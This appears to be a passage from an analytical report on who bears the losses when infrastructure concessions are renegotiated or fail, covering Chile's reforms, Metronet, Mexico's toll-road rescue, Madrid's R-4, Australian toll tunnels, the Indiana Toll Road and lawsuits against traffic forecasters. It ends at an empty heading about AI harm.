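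Most of the added cost did not become profit. Engel (2023), in *Infrastructure and Corruption*, calculates that the gains from bribery came to about 2 per cent of the final cost of the projects with bribes. He argues that competition eliminated the rest, because companies bid below cost when they expected new terms. Renegotiation can therefore make the original price a very poor guide to the final cost, even when the winner earns little extra profit.

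### Reforms meant to make contracts hold

Before Chile changed its law, its 50 concessions had been renegotiated an average of three times each. According to *Renegociación de concesiones en Chile* (Engel, Fischer and colleagues, 2008), these renegotiations transferred about $2.8 billion to the companies, a third of the original $8.5 billion budget for the works. The government often cited the case of a Santiago toll road operator that took on major sewer and subway works without having to compete for them (IJGlobal, *Chile’s PPP legal reform and its impacts*).

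*De nuevo renegociando las concesiones* (Bitran, 2021) describes the main changes made by a law that took effect in April 2010. An independent panel of experts now gives a technical opinion on disputes before they reach arbitration. Governments must put additional works out to tender, and firms related to the existing company may not bid. The law also rules out compensation for unforeseen events that hurt the business, except for certain government actions and for cases named in the contract.

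Engel reports that the amount added to transport contracts by renegotiation during construction fell from 27.6 per cent of investment under the old law to 0.9 per cent under the new one. He counted only the construction period because the newer contracts had had less time to be renegotiated after it. His 2023 figures are the same as those Bitran quoted from a 2020 study, so they don't cover more recent years.

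The law probably caused much of the improvement, since it banned the practice that had made renegotiation so expensive. But the comparison has no control group, and several rules changed at once. The comparison is also stronger evidence that the law restrained governments that wanted extra works than that it held investors to their losses. Santiago's airport is a better example of the latter. When passenger numbers collapsed in the pandemic, the operator demanded a longer contract and threatened international arbitration. By February 2021 the public works ministry had refused, and Bitran argued that the 2010 law left the operator no legal basis for its claim. These figures do not show whether bidders have forecast traffic more carefully since the reform.

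Colombia limited additions to its contracts in 2012, after governments and companies had made more than 400 changes to 25 road concessions. It also barred renegotiation in the first years of a contract, as Peru did. The 2014 update mentions that renegotiation declined in some countries that had adopted reforms, but it gives no before-and-after figures for Colombia, so the effect of Colombia's limits remains unknown. In Peru, CIES's *Reinventar la infraestructura de transportes en el Perú* (2026) concludes that repeated legal changes brought some progress but did not substantially fix the structural problems in infrastructure investment.

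### Contracts that end at a set revenue

Chile also used contracts without a fixed end date. Bidders name the total revenue they want, measured in present value so that money received later counts for less, and the lowest bid wins. The contract ends when the winner has collected that amount.

Suppose the winner asks for $500 million, the discount rate is 6 per cent a year, and the road is forecast to collect $50 million a year. The contract then lasts *T* years, where

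50 × (1 − 1.06^(−*T*)) / 0.06 = 500

which gives about 15.7 years. If tolls are 20 per cent below forecast, the contract runs for 23.8 years, and if they are 20 per cent above, it ends after 11.9. The company collects $500 million in present value each time. Under a fixed term of 15.7 years, the same 20 per cent shortfall would have cost it $100 million in revenue, and it would probably have asked for an extension.

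Bitran reports that renegotiation added 57.2 per cent to the initial investment in fixed-term contracts and 6.1 per cent in variable-term contracts, which are awarded on the lowest present value of revenue. Variable-term contracts extend automatically when traffic is low, which removes a common reason to renegotiate. This also makes the winner's curse less harmful, because a bidder that modestly overestimates traffic gets a longer contract rather than less total revenue. The gap may partly reflect Chile's other reforms if most of the variable-term contracts came after them.

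These contracts still carry some risk. When traffic is low, the company has to run the road for longer, and the extension does not help it make early debt payments. If traffic is low enough, no extension can make up the shortfall. In the example, a road that collects less than $30 million a year would never reach $500 million in present value. Investors would therefore still need to check whether tolls might fall more than 40 per cent below forecast, but they would have much less reason to care whether the forecast was 10 or 20 per cent too high.

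## Failed concessions where the public paid

Renegotiating the contract usually keeps the project company in business. If the company fails anyway, someone has to decide how much of the lenders' and sponsors' losses the public will cover, unless a contract or law has already settled it. After such failures, the public paid under a written guarantee on the London Underground, through a political rescue on Mexico's toll roads, and through compensation set by law on the motorways around Madrid.

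A public rescue, however expensive for taxpayers, can have weakened lenders' checking only if they expected it when they signed. This is because the checking rule in the second section depends on the share of a loss that a party expects to bear.

### Metronet and the 95 per cent guarantee

In April 2003, the Metronet consortium took over the maintenance and modernisation of about two-thirds of the Underground under two 30-year contracts. London Underground paid it a regular charge that varied with the reliability and condition of the lines, so its main risk was higher costs rather than lower passenger numbers. Each of Metronet's two project companies had to pay the first £50 million of extra costs in every seven-and-a-half-year period. Above that, the public sector would pay for any extra spending that an independent arbiter judged economic and efficient, and Metronet would pay for the rest.

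Five companies put £350 million into Metronet in equal shares, and lenders made £2.65 billion available. If Metronet defaulted, Transport for London would repay 95 per cent of what it had borrowed. London Underground had earlier offered to guarantee at least 90 per cent. The National Audit Office's *London Underground PPP* (2004) reports that some lenders had argued for more throughout the negotiations, and that the winning bidders persuaded London Underground that they could not raise enough money without a higher guarantee. Lenders were nervous about political opposition to the contracts and about the recent collapse of Railtrack, which owned Britain's railway tracks.

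Lenders to the three Underground contracts still charged about £450 million more than the government would have paid to borrow the same £3.8 billion. The Department for Transport considered the extra cost reasonable, partly because lenders would scrutinise the deals and the companies' performance, but the guarantee gave lenders little reason to do so.

Suppose a bank has lent £100 million, sees a 10 per cent chance of losing it all, and could halve that chance by monitoring the work closely. Monitoring would save the bank £5 million on average if it had no guarantee, but only £250,000 if a guarantee covered 95 per cent of the loan. That may be less than the cost of hiring engineers to do the monitoring.

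Metronet's lenders behaved much as one would expect from this example. The National Audit Office's *The failure of Metronet* (2009) found that they tracked how fast the company spent money but did not closely compare its spending with the work it completed. Metronet could draw on its loans without proving that it was delivering what the contract required. By March 2005 it had finished none of the eight stations then due, yet the lenders and London Underground agreed that it could skip the arbiter's annual review. London Underground agreed because it feared that the arbiter would rely on poor data and make the public pay some of the extra costs.

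In October 2005, Metronet's two companies forecast extra costs of £27 million and £35 million, both below the £50 million threshold. By February 2006 the combined forecast was £1.2 billion, and by March 2007 it was £1.8 billion. Some of the early stations cost more than three times the original bid. In June 2007, Metronet finally asked the arbiter for an extra £551 million over the following year for one of the companies. The arbiter provisionally allowed £121 million, and two days later both companies went into administration, a form of insolvency.

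The auditor mostly blamed Metronet's governance and leadership, so the guarantee was probably not the main cause. Metronet's five shareholders were also its main suppliers, and many decisions needed all of them to agree. No guarantee covered the £350 million they had invested, but they could earn money from supplying Metronet even if their shares became worthless. Balfour Beatty could have recovered its investment with a gross margin of 15 per cent on its sales to Metronet, while Thames Water would have needed 82 per cent. Thames Water therefore had much more reason to worry about Metronet itself, but it could not impose changes on the other shareholders.

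Lenders to Tube Lines, which held the third Underground contract, had the same 95 per cent protection, but the company put its major contracts out to tender and was still operating when the auditor reported in 2009. Guaranteed debt alone therefore did not make a company fail within six years. Metronet's guarantee seems to have removed a check that might have caught the problem sooner, although even a diligent bank would have struggled with Metronet's cost data, which were too poor for its own managers to rely on.

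The lenders eventually stopped lending, with about £1 billion still undrawn, which reduced the public's bill. It is hard to know how much credit they deserve for this, because three weeks before the collapse Transport for London warned Metronet that the guarantee might not cover new debt. A bank that knew of the warning may have stopped because it could have lost the full amount of any further loan.

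### Metronet's bill

In February 2008, London Underground bought 95 per cent of Metronet's debt for £1.75 billion, using a £1.7 billion government grant. The taxpayer's loss was smaller, because the public also got the track, stations and other work that Metronet had completed. The National Audit Office estimated the loss at between £170 million and £410 million, the difference between everything the public sector had spent (£5.04 billion to £5.10 billion) and what an efficient company financed by debt would have needed for the same work (£4.69 billion to £4.87 billion).

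In UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on failure of Metronet* (2010), Edward Leigh, the chairman of the Public Accounts Committee, used the top of this range. He also criticised the department for ignoring a 2004 warning against a hands-off approach. Officials had expected lenders and shareholders to find and fix problems because they had their own money to protect. This supports the objection, raised in the first section, that governments may check less once they believe someone else is checking.

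Metronet's private investors lost an estimated £452 million, not counting any profits the shareholders made as suppliers. The shareholders lost all of the £350 million they had invested, and lenders or their insurers lost the other £100 million or so. The banks had lent £627 million, of which about £31 million was unprotected, and had earned roughly £30 million in fees and interest margins, before their own costs. The bondholders had private insurance as well as the public guarantee. The department had counted on the lenders for scrutiny, but they stood to lose only about 5 per cent of what Metronet owed them.

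Lenders could clearly foresee this. In March 2002, a year before Metronet started work, the minister Lord McIntosh confirmed to the House of Lords that the government had issued a letter of comfort underwriting 95 per cent of the debt, according to the parliamentary record, Hansard (2002). Five days later, another minister told the Commons that the government was not issuing a guarantee. The statements could both be correct, since Transport for London gave the formal guarantee and the government only assured lenders that it would not stand by if London Underground could not pay. The distinction hardly mattered to a bank deciding how carefully to monitor Metronet.

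### Mexico's race for the shortest concession

Between 1989 and 1994, Mexico awarded more than 50 toll-road concessions covering over 5,000 kilometres, at a cost of about $13 billion. Each went to the bidder that offered to return the road to the government soonest. *A Credit Review Of Mexico's Toll Road Sector* (Ortiz, Bain and Carniado, 2006), a Standard & Poor's study, explains that officials wanted the roads back quickly to avoid public anger over privatisation. The law allowed concessions of up to 15 years, but bidders offered about ten on average. The winning bid for the road from Mexico City to Toluca was two years and four months.

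A short concession requires high tolls. A $200 million road that carries 10 million trips a year can recover its cost in ten years at $2 a trip, ignoring interest and running costs. Recovering it in two and a half years takes $8 a trip, even if the higher price deters nobody. Mexican tolls ranged from 16 to 62 US cents per kilometre, compared with 2 to 9 cents in the United States, and many truck drivers stayed on the free parallel roads that the law required.

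The contracts also made it less risky to offer a short term. Most guaranteed a volume of traffic, and if fewer vehicles came, the company could ask for more time to recover its investment. A bidder could therefore win by offering a term it did not expect to keep.

Almost all the debt came from Mexican commercial banks, some of them owned by the government. Ruster (1997), in *A Retrospective on the Mexican Toll Road Program (1989–94)*, reports that the government-owned banks lent large sums with little or no due diligence. They often waived their own conditions for releasing money, including a satisfactory review of the traffic study. Lenders rarely hired an independent engineer. When investors employed their own traffic consultants, the fieldwork lasted only a week or two.

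Banks asked for more equity as the programme went on, and the companies' contributions rose from between 25 and 30 per cent of project costs to about 50 per cent. This added less to the owners' potential losses than it should have, because the owners were builders and contributed mostly by leaving some of their construction payments in the project. If a road really costs $100 million to build and the builder prices the work at $200 million, it can borrow $100 million, spend all of it on construction and count the other $100 million as equity. It has then put up half the money on paper without risking any of its own cash. Ruster thinks loans covered the entire true cost of some roads, and cites estimates that builders' gross margins averaged between 35 and 50 per cent of total costs.

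The roads performed badly even before the peso collapsed in December 1994. Of 32 roads with traffic data for that month, only five carried more than the guaranteed volume, and 17 carried less than half of it. Construction cost $2.6 million to $2.8 million per kilometre, against an original estimate of $1.7 million. Few of the loans had fixed rates, and the currency crisis then pushed interest rates on most projects above 100 per cent a year.

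### The rescue of 1997

In August 1997, the government announced that it would take over many of the roads and their debts. The transport secretary blamed high tolls, poor planning and overambitious construction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mexico to Buy Failing Private Toll Highways*. Accounts differ on the size of the rescue.

| Source | Taken over | Debt assumed | Equity lost |
|---|---|---|---|
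| Los Angeles Times | 25 highways | $7.8 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Ruster | 23 road projects | 60 billion pesos, plus 19 billion pesos in cash | not given |
| Ortiz and colleagues | 20 concessions covering 22 highways | about $5 billion in bank loans | about $3 billion |

The lowest debt figure covers only bank loans. It matches Ruster's estimate that the banks held $4.5 billion to $5.5 billion in toll-road loans that borrowers were not repaying. The other two figures probably also include unpaid interest and money owed to other creditors.

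The final cost to taxpayers is harder to estimate because the government also took over the toll revenue, which it expected to repay all but $2.5 billion over 15 years. Engel, Fischer and Galetovic write in *Privatizing Highways in Latin America* (2003) that taxpayers spent more than $8 billion on the bailout. Carpintero and Gomez-Ibañez later argued in *Mexico's Private Toll Road Program Reconsidered* that it cost the government little in budget terms and that many of the highways were worth building. These views are easier to reconcile if the $8 billion is what the government took on in 1997 and the smaller cost is what remained after years of tolls. Either way, the banks no longer had to wait for toll revenue or bear the risk that it would fall short.

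The owners of the roads that the government took over got no compensation for their shares. They probably lost less than the $3 billion or more shown in the table, since much of the equity consisted of their own construction margins. The other 32 concessions stayed in private hands, and the government extended them by an average of 20 years, so future drivers on those roads paid for the rescue through extra years of tolls.

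### Whether Mexican lenders expected a rescue

No Mexican contract promised to repay the banks. Ruster repeats a story that lenders had an implicit understanding that the government would cover failed projects. Ortiz and colleagues write that many bidders believed the same because the federal government was involved. Both accounts date from after the collapse, when people had good reason to say they had relied on the government.

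The timing provides better evidence. The government extended the Toluca concession by 11 years in 1991, while it was still awarding other roads, and by 1993 it had to renegotiate many contracts. A bank lending in 1993 had already seen the government rescue struggling projects, while a bank lending in 1989 could only guess whether it would. If expecting a rescue made banks check forecasts less carefully, the later loans should have relied on worse forecasts than the early ones, unless banks had also learned from the first failures.

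The loan terms and the banks' later retreat suggest that lenders were not sure of a full and prompt rescue. Interest rates on peso loans to the projects were often 10 to 15 percentage points higher than the government's own borrowing rate. As more road operators missed loan payments, banks became less willing to finance new roads, and some that had underwritten large loans could not find other lenders to share them.

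The banks may also have been unable to check the traffic forecasts properly. Ruster found them weak at credit analysis and risk management, and the government gave bidders and lenders too little time for proper traffic studies. Expecting a rescue probably made the state-owned banks less careful, but even banks that feared losses might have missed the errors. A builder that inflated its price to $200 million, as in the example above, would have had little reason to worry about the traffic forecast even if it knew that no rescue would come.

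### Madrid's R-4 and the law on unfinished concessions

Spain's radial motorways are toll roads that run out from Madrid, roughly parallel to older, free motorways. The R-4 runs south to Ocaña. In December 2000 the government awarded it to a group that included the road operator Cintra and two savings banks, and the group's project company signed the contract in March 2001.

The company bore the risk of low traffic, and the courts held investors to that part of the contract. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2014 and 2015 that the state did not have to restore a motorway concession's finances after a fall in traffic, according to the law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo's *Se cierran las vías jurídicas para que las concesionarias* (2019). In October 2019 the court also rejected damages claims by two motorway companies in liquidation, including the R-4's.

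But for early termination, the contract referred to a 1972 motorway law under which the state owes compensation for the land and works it takes back, even if the concession ends because the company is insolvent. The reasoning is that the public should not get a finished road for free. The state therefore owed a lender to the R-4 nothing if traffic was poor but the company survived, but had to pay for the road if traffic was so poor that the company became insolvent.

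A court declared the R-4 company insolvent in October 2012 and ordered its liquidation in May 2017. A state-owned company took over the motorway in February 2018, and the government terminated the contract that July. The government and the creditors then argued for years about how much the government owed. The *Resolución de 26 de diciembre de 2025*, published in Spain's official gazette (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2026), gives the results of two successive calculations.

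| | December 2021 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total compensation | €181.3 million | €281.1 million |
| Withheld until outstanding matters are settled | €295.1 million | €146.8 million |
| Payable on account | −€113.7 million | €134.4 million |

In its first calculation, the government withheld more than the entire compensation, so it paid nothing. In January and March 2022, the Supreme Court upheld some objections to this method, and the government had to revise it. The rulings did not all favour the creditors. One required the company to hand over the motorway in normal working order, so the state could deduct the cost of some repairs. The rulings also affected another motorway concession that the government was settling in 2025.

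In the revised calculation, the government valued the R-4 company's investment at €534.2 million and subtracted €253.0 million for land expropriations. The government also owes interest for the delay, at the legal rate plus 1.5 percentage points. If the total rate averaged 4.5 per cent, seven years and a few months of simple interest would add about €44 million to the €134.4 million. A final decision was due within six months, and the creditors' case against the 2021 calculation was still before the Supreme Court.

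### What R-4's lenders could expect

The law was almost 30 years old when the R-4 company signed, and the contract cited it by article. Any competent lawyer working for the lenders would have found it, so in principle this route to public payment was as foreseeable as Metronet's guarantee, but the amount was harder to foresee. In 2021 the government still calculated that it owed nothing, and the creditors waited more than seven years after termination for the first figure above zero.

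In a simplified example, lenders put €400 million into a road that costs €600 million, and the company fails because few drivers use it. If the state pays €530 million for the works, the lenders recover everything, however bad the traffic forecast was. If it makes deductions like the R-4's and pays €280 million, they lose 30 per cent of their money. Lenders who expected full repayment would have had little reason to test the forecast, but they would still have had a reason to check construction and land costs, because the compensation depended on both. Lenders who feared large deductions, or a long wait, would still have cared about traffic.

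The settlement documents concern what the state owes and don't show how carefully anyone tested the R-4's forecast. Baeza and Vassallo found that the Spanish forecasts they examined were mostly far too high. They blamed renegotiation, but termination payments could have had the same effect. The case is therefore good evidence that the law shifted part of a private loss to the public, but only weak evidence that it made anyone check forecasts less carefully.

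The money may not go to the original lenders. By 2019 the government was dealing with new owners of the debt. The creditors that later went to court were the bank Kommunalkredit Austria and three securitisation funds, which hold loans on behalf of investors. If an original lender sold its loan at a steep discount, it has already taken its loss, and the buyer will gain from whatever the state pays.

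Mexico's rescue was a bailout, but the R-4's compensation and Metronet's guarantee strictly were not, because the lenders never agreed to bear those losses. A promise in a contract or a law may still weaken future lenders' checking more than an occasional bailout does, because they can rely on the promise from the first day.

### What three failures cannot establish

These cases are well known because they went wrong, so they are not evidence of how often concessions fail. In the Moody's study mentioned earlier, only about 4 per cent of partnership loans defaulted within ten years. In Mexico, by contrast, the government took over about 40 per cent of the national programme.

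In a World Bank study, *Fiscal Risks from Early Termination of Public-Private Partnerships in Infrastructure*, Herrera Dappe, Melecky and Turkgulu (2022) assess what governments in a sample of developing countries might have to pay when partnerships end early, and look for patterns in which ones do. Their study is a better basis for budgeting than a list of failed concessions because it also counts the contracts that survive.

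A government with 50 concessions might owe $200 million on each one that failed. If each has a 4 per cent chance of failing over ten years, the government should expect two failures, costing $400 million. But concessions do not fail independently. If a currency crisis causes 40 per cent of them to fail, as happened in Mexico, the government owes $4 billion at a time when tax revenue is also falling. An average based on years without a crisis would badly understate that risk.

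Such payments also overstate the eventual loss if the government gets a useful road or railway in return. Herrera Dappe, Foster and colleagues (2023), in the World Bank book *Off the Books*, warn that infrastructure often costs significantly more than expected, whether governments build it directly, use state-owned companies or sign partnerships. Before Metronet, London Underground managed the Jubilee line extension and the Central line upgrade itself, with cost overruns of more than 30 per cent. The taxpayer's loss on Metronet was between 4 and 10 per cent of what the work should have cost. These percentages measure different things, but the public would have carried some risk even without a concession.

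Lenders may also expect a rescue when many roads fail together, because a government that would let one road go bankrupt may find it much harder to abandon 20 at once, along with the banks that financed them. A lender that foresees this has less reason to worry about a recession that would ruin every road than about a mistake that would ruin only its own.

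## Failed concessions where private investors paid

Australian state governments have a record of refusing to renegotiate toll-road contracts, according to Oxera's *Disincentivising overbidding for toll road concessions* (2012), a study for the federal government. Investors there had much less reason to expect a rescue than the banks that lent to Mexico's roads. Yet four city tunnels that opened between 2005 and 2012 had very bad forecasts, and investors bore most of the loss. This suggests that the fear of loss was not enough to make investors test forecasts properly.

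### Four tunnels in Sydney and Brisbane

| Tunnel | Opened | Traffic against forecast | What happened to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross City, Sydney | 2005 | About a third of forecast at opening | Receivership |
| Lane Cove, Sydney | 2007 | 37% below forecast in the first year | Receivership in January 2010 |
| Clem7, Brisbane | 2010 | Under 30,000 vehicles a day, against 60,000 forecast for opening | Insolvency in February 2011 |
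| Airport Link, Brisbane | 2012 | Between a quarter and a third of forecast | Receivership in early 2013 |

The Cross City company made its tunnel free for five weeks. According to the consultancy Frontier Economics, traffic jumped, then dropped as soon as the toll returned, and halving the toll had much less effect than removing it. Drivers evidently knew about the tunnel but did not think it was worth the price. According to TunnelTalk, the original forecast was 70,000 vehicles a day in 2005 and 90,000 by 2013, but only 36,000 a day used the tunnel in the first half of 2013. *Case studies of recent Australian toll road projects* (Kanowski, 2011) reports that traffic in the Lane Cove Tunnel was also well below forecast four years after it opened.

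Clem7 is the best documented of the four because its investors went to court. Its owners raised about A$700 million from shareholders and A$1.4 billion in bank loans, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2015). Traffic was supposed to reach 100,000 vehicles a day within 18 months. Instead, the company halved its tolls and lost A$1.67 billion in its first financial year of operation, according to The Melbourne Urbanist's *Why do major infrastructure projects fail?* (2010). It owed A$1.3 billion when it collapsed (Business News Australia, *Traffic forecasters sued for Clem7 numbers*), and the tunnel later sold for A$618 million. Even if the lenders received all of that, they were still owed about A$680 million, and the shareholders got nothing from the sale.

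Airport Link was larger. It cost A$4.9 billion and had about A$3.1 billion of debt (Love, Smith and Regan 2017, *Financing of Public Private Partnerships*). Its builders also lost an estimated A$500 million on construction.

Some public money was involved. Love and colleagues list government capital or loans for three of the six motorways they studied, but give no amounts. Queensland Motorways, which bought Clem7, belonged to the state government at the time (Road Pricing, *Australian toll road lawsuit successful*, 2016). But it paid only about a fifth of the tunnel's construction cost, so the sale did not rescue the original investors. Brisbane got two working tunnels, mostly at private expense.

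### The Indiana Toll Road

An Australian-Spanish group paid the state of Indiana $3.8 billion in 2006 for the right to run an existing toll road and collect its tolls. The group's company filed for bankruptcy in September 2014. Low traffic was part of the problem. Brookings' *The Indiana Toll Road* reports that the road needed nearly 11 million toll-paying trucks in 2010 to break even and got about half that. But FHWA's *Indiana Toll Road*, a case study by the US highway agency, reports that revenue improved substantially between 2006 and 2011 while the debt grew from $3.4 billion to $6.0 billion.

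The debt grew because of an interest-rate swap, a contract that let the company make low payments at first in return for higher ones later. The owners planned to refinance before the high payments arrived. Then interest rates fell, which made the swap very expensive to end. For example, a company that has promised to pay 5 per cent on $3 billion when the market rate is 2 per cent is overpaying by $90 million a year. If the swap had 15 years left, the company would have to pay about $1.2 billion to end it.

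IFM Investors bought the road in 2015 for about $5.7 billion, 50 percent more than the first owners had paid. Nearly all of that went to the lenders, who were owed $6 billion, according to the Associated Press (2015). The lenders therefore recovered most of their money, and the first owners received nothing from the sale. The state had already received its $3.8 billion and was largely shielded from the bankruptcy, according to Streetsblog's *The Indiana Toll Road and the Dark Side of Privately Financed Highways* (2014).

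In Indiana, the loss clearly stayed with private investors, but the case is weak evidence about traffic forecasts because an investor could have predicted the traffic fairly well and still lost everything on the swap.

### Why investors relied on high forecasts

The people who prepared a bid were often not the ones who would lose most if it was wrong. New Matilda's *Tunnels And Toll-Roads* (2016) describes how the builder Leighton and the investment bank ABN Amro set up the Clem7 company. They hired a traffic forecaster, now called AECOM, for about A$2.5 million. Shareholders later alleged that up to A$1 million of the fee depended on winning the contract. If so, a cautious forecast that lost the bid would have cost the forecaster up to 40 per cent of its fee. Kanowski notes that such success fees often make up for a discount on the basic fee.

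Oxera thinks builders and investment banks push harder to win than road operators do because their interest in the project is shorter-term. As with Metronet's shareholders, a builder's profit from its contract can exceed what it loses on its shares, so it has little reason to pay for a check that might stop the project. Construction can also lose money, as it did on Airport Link, but a bidder is unlikely to have planned for a loss.

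Many of Clem7's shares went to the public. One couple bought 40,000 units for their family pension fund and said they lost A$40,000. The offer document gave the forecaster's "base" case, meant for shareholders, and left out a more conservative "bank" case meant for lenders. This supports the earlier finding that forecasts made for banks are less inflated. Here the same firm made both forecasts for the same road, so differences between roads cannot explain the gap. The more conservative forecast did not protect the banks, which still lent A$1.4 billion.

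Investors could easily have checked the forecast by asking the forecaster for its older work. The shareholders alleged that its forecasts for Brisbane City Council a year or two earlier were about 50 per cent lower. They also alleged that it considered its own low case the most realistic, according to another judgment of the Federal Court of Australia. Love and colleagues give the published forecast for the first year as 91,000 vehicles a day. Half of that is about 45,000, which is still far above the roughly 27,000 that used the tunnel each day in 2016, but low enough to make an investor reconsider.

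It is unclear how many shareholders looked at the forecast. The judge thought it conceivable that many had never read it, and that professional investors had given it little weight because they knew how uncertain such models are. He was considering what the shareholders might have to prove, not making a finding.

Heavy borrowing added to the pressure on bidders to inflate their forecasts. Suppose a bidder wants a loan with repayments of $100 million a year, and its lenders require $1.30 of income after running costs for every dollar of repayments. The bidder must then forecast $130 million a year. If its honest forecast is $110 million, it must put in more of its own money, drop out or raise the forecast by $20 million.

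Governments rewarded bidders with high traffic forecasts. They usually fixed the design, the tolls and the rate of toll increases in advance, so bidders differed mainly in how much traffic they expected, and the winner was often whoever offered the largest upfront payment. Kanowski reports that rival forecasts for the same road could differ by up to 100 per cent. This was an obvious warning sign, but the government's technical reviewers were asked to check methods, not assumptions. Oxera found that when bidders arranged their own reviews, the reviewer's role was often reduced to little more than a formality.

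The bidders did spend money on forecasting. Someone asked Kanowski's team why anyone would pay $5 million for traffic modelling without wanting an accurate forecast. Oxera's account suggests that a bidder also needs a forecast high enough to win.

About halfway through its work, Kanowski's team had found little support for the idea that bidders systematically manipulated forecasts. Oxera also doubts that they set out to deceive. An internal email from the Clem7 forecaster in July 2006 describes something between honest error and deceit. It listed 20 key assumptions, all within a plausible range, but with "each being pulled to the most favourable position for the revenue". A reviewer who examined the assumptions one at a time could have passed them all, but small changes like these compound. If a forecast is the product of 20 numbers and each is 3 per cent too high, the result is 81 per cent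 too high (1.03^20 ≈ 1.81), though real traffic models are more complicated.

### Suing the forecasters

In 2012 Clem7's receivers, one of its banks and a group of shareholders all sued AECOM's Australian company, which had written the forecast. The receivers claimed A$1.68 billion. According to InfraPPP's *AECOM settles lawsuit over Australian toll road*, AECOM settled with the receivers and the bank in 2015 for A$280 million. That is more than 100 times its fee. Infrastructure Investor's *AECOM settles Australia toll road lawsuit* (2015) describes the case as the first in Australia brought by the private operator of a failed toll road.

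The shareholders' case settled a year later for A$121 million for 696 investors, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 8)* (2016). Of this, A$19 million went to legal costs, and the company that funded the lawsuit took a commission. The claimants' law firm, Maurice Blackburn, says the settlement included no admission of liability. AECOM may not have paid the whole sum itself, because it had also brought claims against Leighton, the bank and others for a share of any damages, and the terms are confidential.

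Airport Link's receivers sued the engineering firm Arup for A$2.2 billion, and that case did reach trial. Arup's former lead forecaster agreed under questioning that his model had treated the toll route as cheaper because drivers paid electronically, and that this was "totally and utterly absurd". Arup settled soon afterwards, reportedly for more than A$100 million, according to Global Construction Review's *Arup settles Australian lawsuit over “utterly absurd” traffic forecasts*. Kanowski mentions local evidence that electronic payment makes a toll feel smaller, so the idea behind the error had some basis. But a reviewer who ran the model with and without electronic tolls could probably have caught the error before anyone lent money.

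Liability therefore cost forecasters a great deal, but whether it improved forecasts is much less clear. The payments came nine or ten years after the Clem7 forecast. The law the shareholders relied on was already in force in 2006, and it did not stop the forecaster from agreeing to publish its numbers. Perhaps the forecaster thought a lawsuit was unlikely, because nobody had yet won one of this kind in Australia.

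The forecasters also could not have paid for the full loss, which is an example of Shavell's judgment-proof problem. AECOM's Australian company had net assets of about A$166 million, a tenth of what the receivers claimed. ENR's *Arup Settles $1.7B Australia Toll Road Revenue Forecast Suit* reports that Airport Link's receivers settled because they expected a judgment to bankrupt Arup and leave less for investors. A parent company or insurer might cover part of the loss, but probably not billions.

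Some forecasters responded by leaving the business, including AECOM, which stopped forecasting toll-road traffic in Australia. The engineering group WSP told ENR that its US business does not produce such forecasts for outside investors, and an executive at another design firm wondered whether the work was becoming uninsurable. Raymond Tillman, a forecasting consultant, thought the lawsuits had sped up a more critical examination of forecasts that had already begun. He also said that a cleverer analyst could have reached the same numbers by a method that left only the analyst's judgement open to attack. If he is right, the threat of a lawsuit may lead forecasters to choose methods they can defend in court, even if those methods are no more accurate.

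Investors have also made claims against the banks behind a deal. Infrastructure Investor's *Settlement shows cost of getting traffic forecasts wrong* reports that Macquarie Capital settled for $38 million after the bond insurer Syncora accused it of using inflated projections to secure a toll-road acquisition.

### Leaving demand risk to governments

Investors were slow to react to the first failures. The Cross City Tunnel opened in 2005 with a third of its expected traffic, yet Clem7's owners sold its shares to the public the following year. Those shareholders later complained that the offer document did not mention Cross City. Lane Cove had a poor first year in 2007–08, but investors still committed to Airport Link in 2008.

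Loan prices followed a similar pattern. Love and colleagues report that banks charged 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points above the market rate during construction of EastLink, a Melbourne toll road financed in 2004. They charged 1.5 points for Clem7 two years later. Credit may have been cheaper everywhere by then, but the banks do not seem to have charged extra because of what had just happened in Sydney. The margin for Airport Link was higher, at 1.9 points, but by 2008 the financial crisis was raising the price of most loans.

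Love and colleagues say that the next contracts were designed to limit demand risk. Peninsula Link, a Melbourne motorway financed in 2010, has no tolls, and the state pays the company for keeping it available. NorthConnex in Sydney, agreed in 2014, joins two existing toll roads whose traffic investors could already observe. The contracts therefore changed about five years after the first bad opening. In that time, investors financed two more tunnels that failed, which together cost almost A$8 billion to build.

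The failures were only one cause. Foreign lenders withdrew after the financial crisis, the companies that insured toll-road bonds collapsed, and new banking rules made long loans more expensive. Governments also had reason to change course because they wanted bidders for future roads.

A government can also spare investors the risk by building a road, waiting until traffic has settled and then leasing it, as happened with Highway 407 in Canada. Oxera points out that the biggest forecasting errors are for the opening year, so a buyer who arrives later avoids them. But the public bears the early risk, and private firms have no chance to improve the design. Investors like roads with an operating history. *No Shortage of Investors Lining Up to Operate Bankrupt Toll Road* (Dawid, 2014) reports that when the Indiana company went bankrupt, some of the world's largest pension funds formed groups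 to bid for the road.

The Indiana sale shows some signs of better scrutiny. IFM borrowed only about 43 per cent of the price, whereas the first owners had borrowed about 85 per cent, according to the ABI. Investors with eight years of traffic records chose safer financing for a road they could evaluate. On new roads, though, investors seem to have withdrawn rather than scrutinised forecasts more closely. Frontier Economics warns that if governments take over the risk, the errors will continue unnoticed and the wrong roads will still get built. Little evidence apart from Tillman's remark suggests that forecasts for new roads became more accurate.

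### Roads that survived a bad start

Investors who reject every new toll road will also reject some good ones. Melbourne's CityLink took seven years to reach its forecast traffic, and Bain (2016) asks whether it would survive that long today. Sydney's M7 opened with traffic 50 per cent below forecast, a larger shortfall than Lane Cove's, but later came close to its forecasts as developers built on the land around it. The size of the error at opening was therefore not enough to predict which roads would fail, because debt and later growth also mattered.

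The type of road also mattered. People interviewed by Kanowski's team thought a long surface road with many entrances was less risky than a short tunnel, which costs more per kilometre and often competes with a free road directly above it. All four Australian failures were tunnels, so they may be better evidence about tunnels than about investors. Love and colleagues count 14 privately financed toll roads operating in Australia in 2015, so failure was common but far from universal.

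The four tunnels show that putting private money at risk does not guarantee a sound forecast, but testing whether it makes any difference would require a comparison with similar tunnels whose backers had nothing to lose. The closest comparison in Kanowski's study is Brisbane's Go Between Bridge, which the city council owns. Soon after opening in 2010, the bridge carried 11,700 vehicles a day, against a forecast of 12,800. The forecast assumed a toll of $2.70, but drivers were paying $1, so the forecast was probably too high as well.

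## Who pays for AI harm under current contracts and laws

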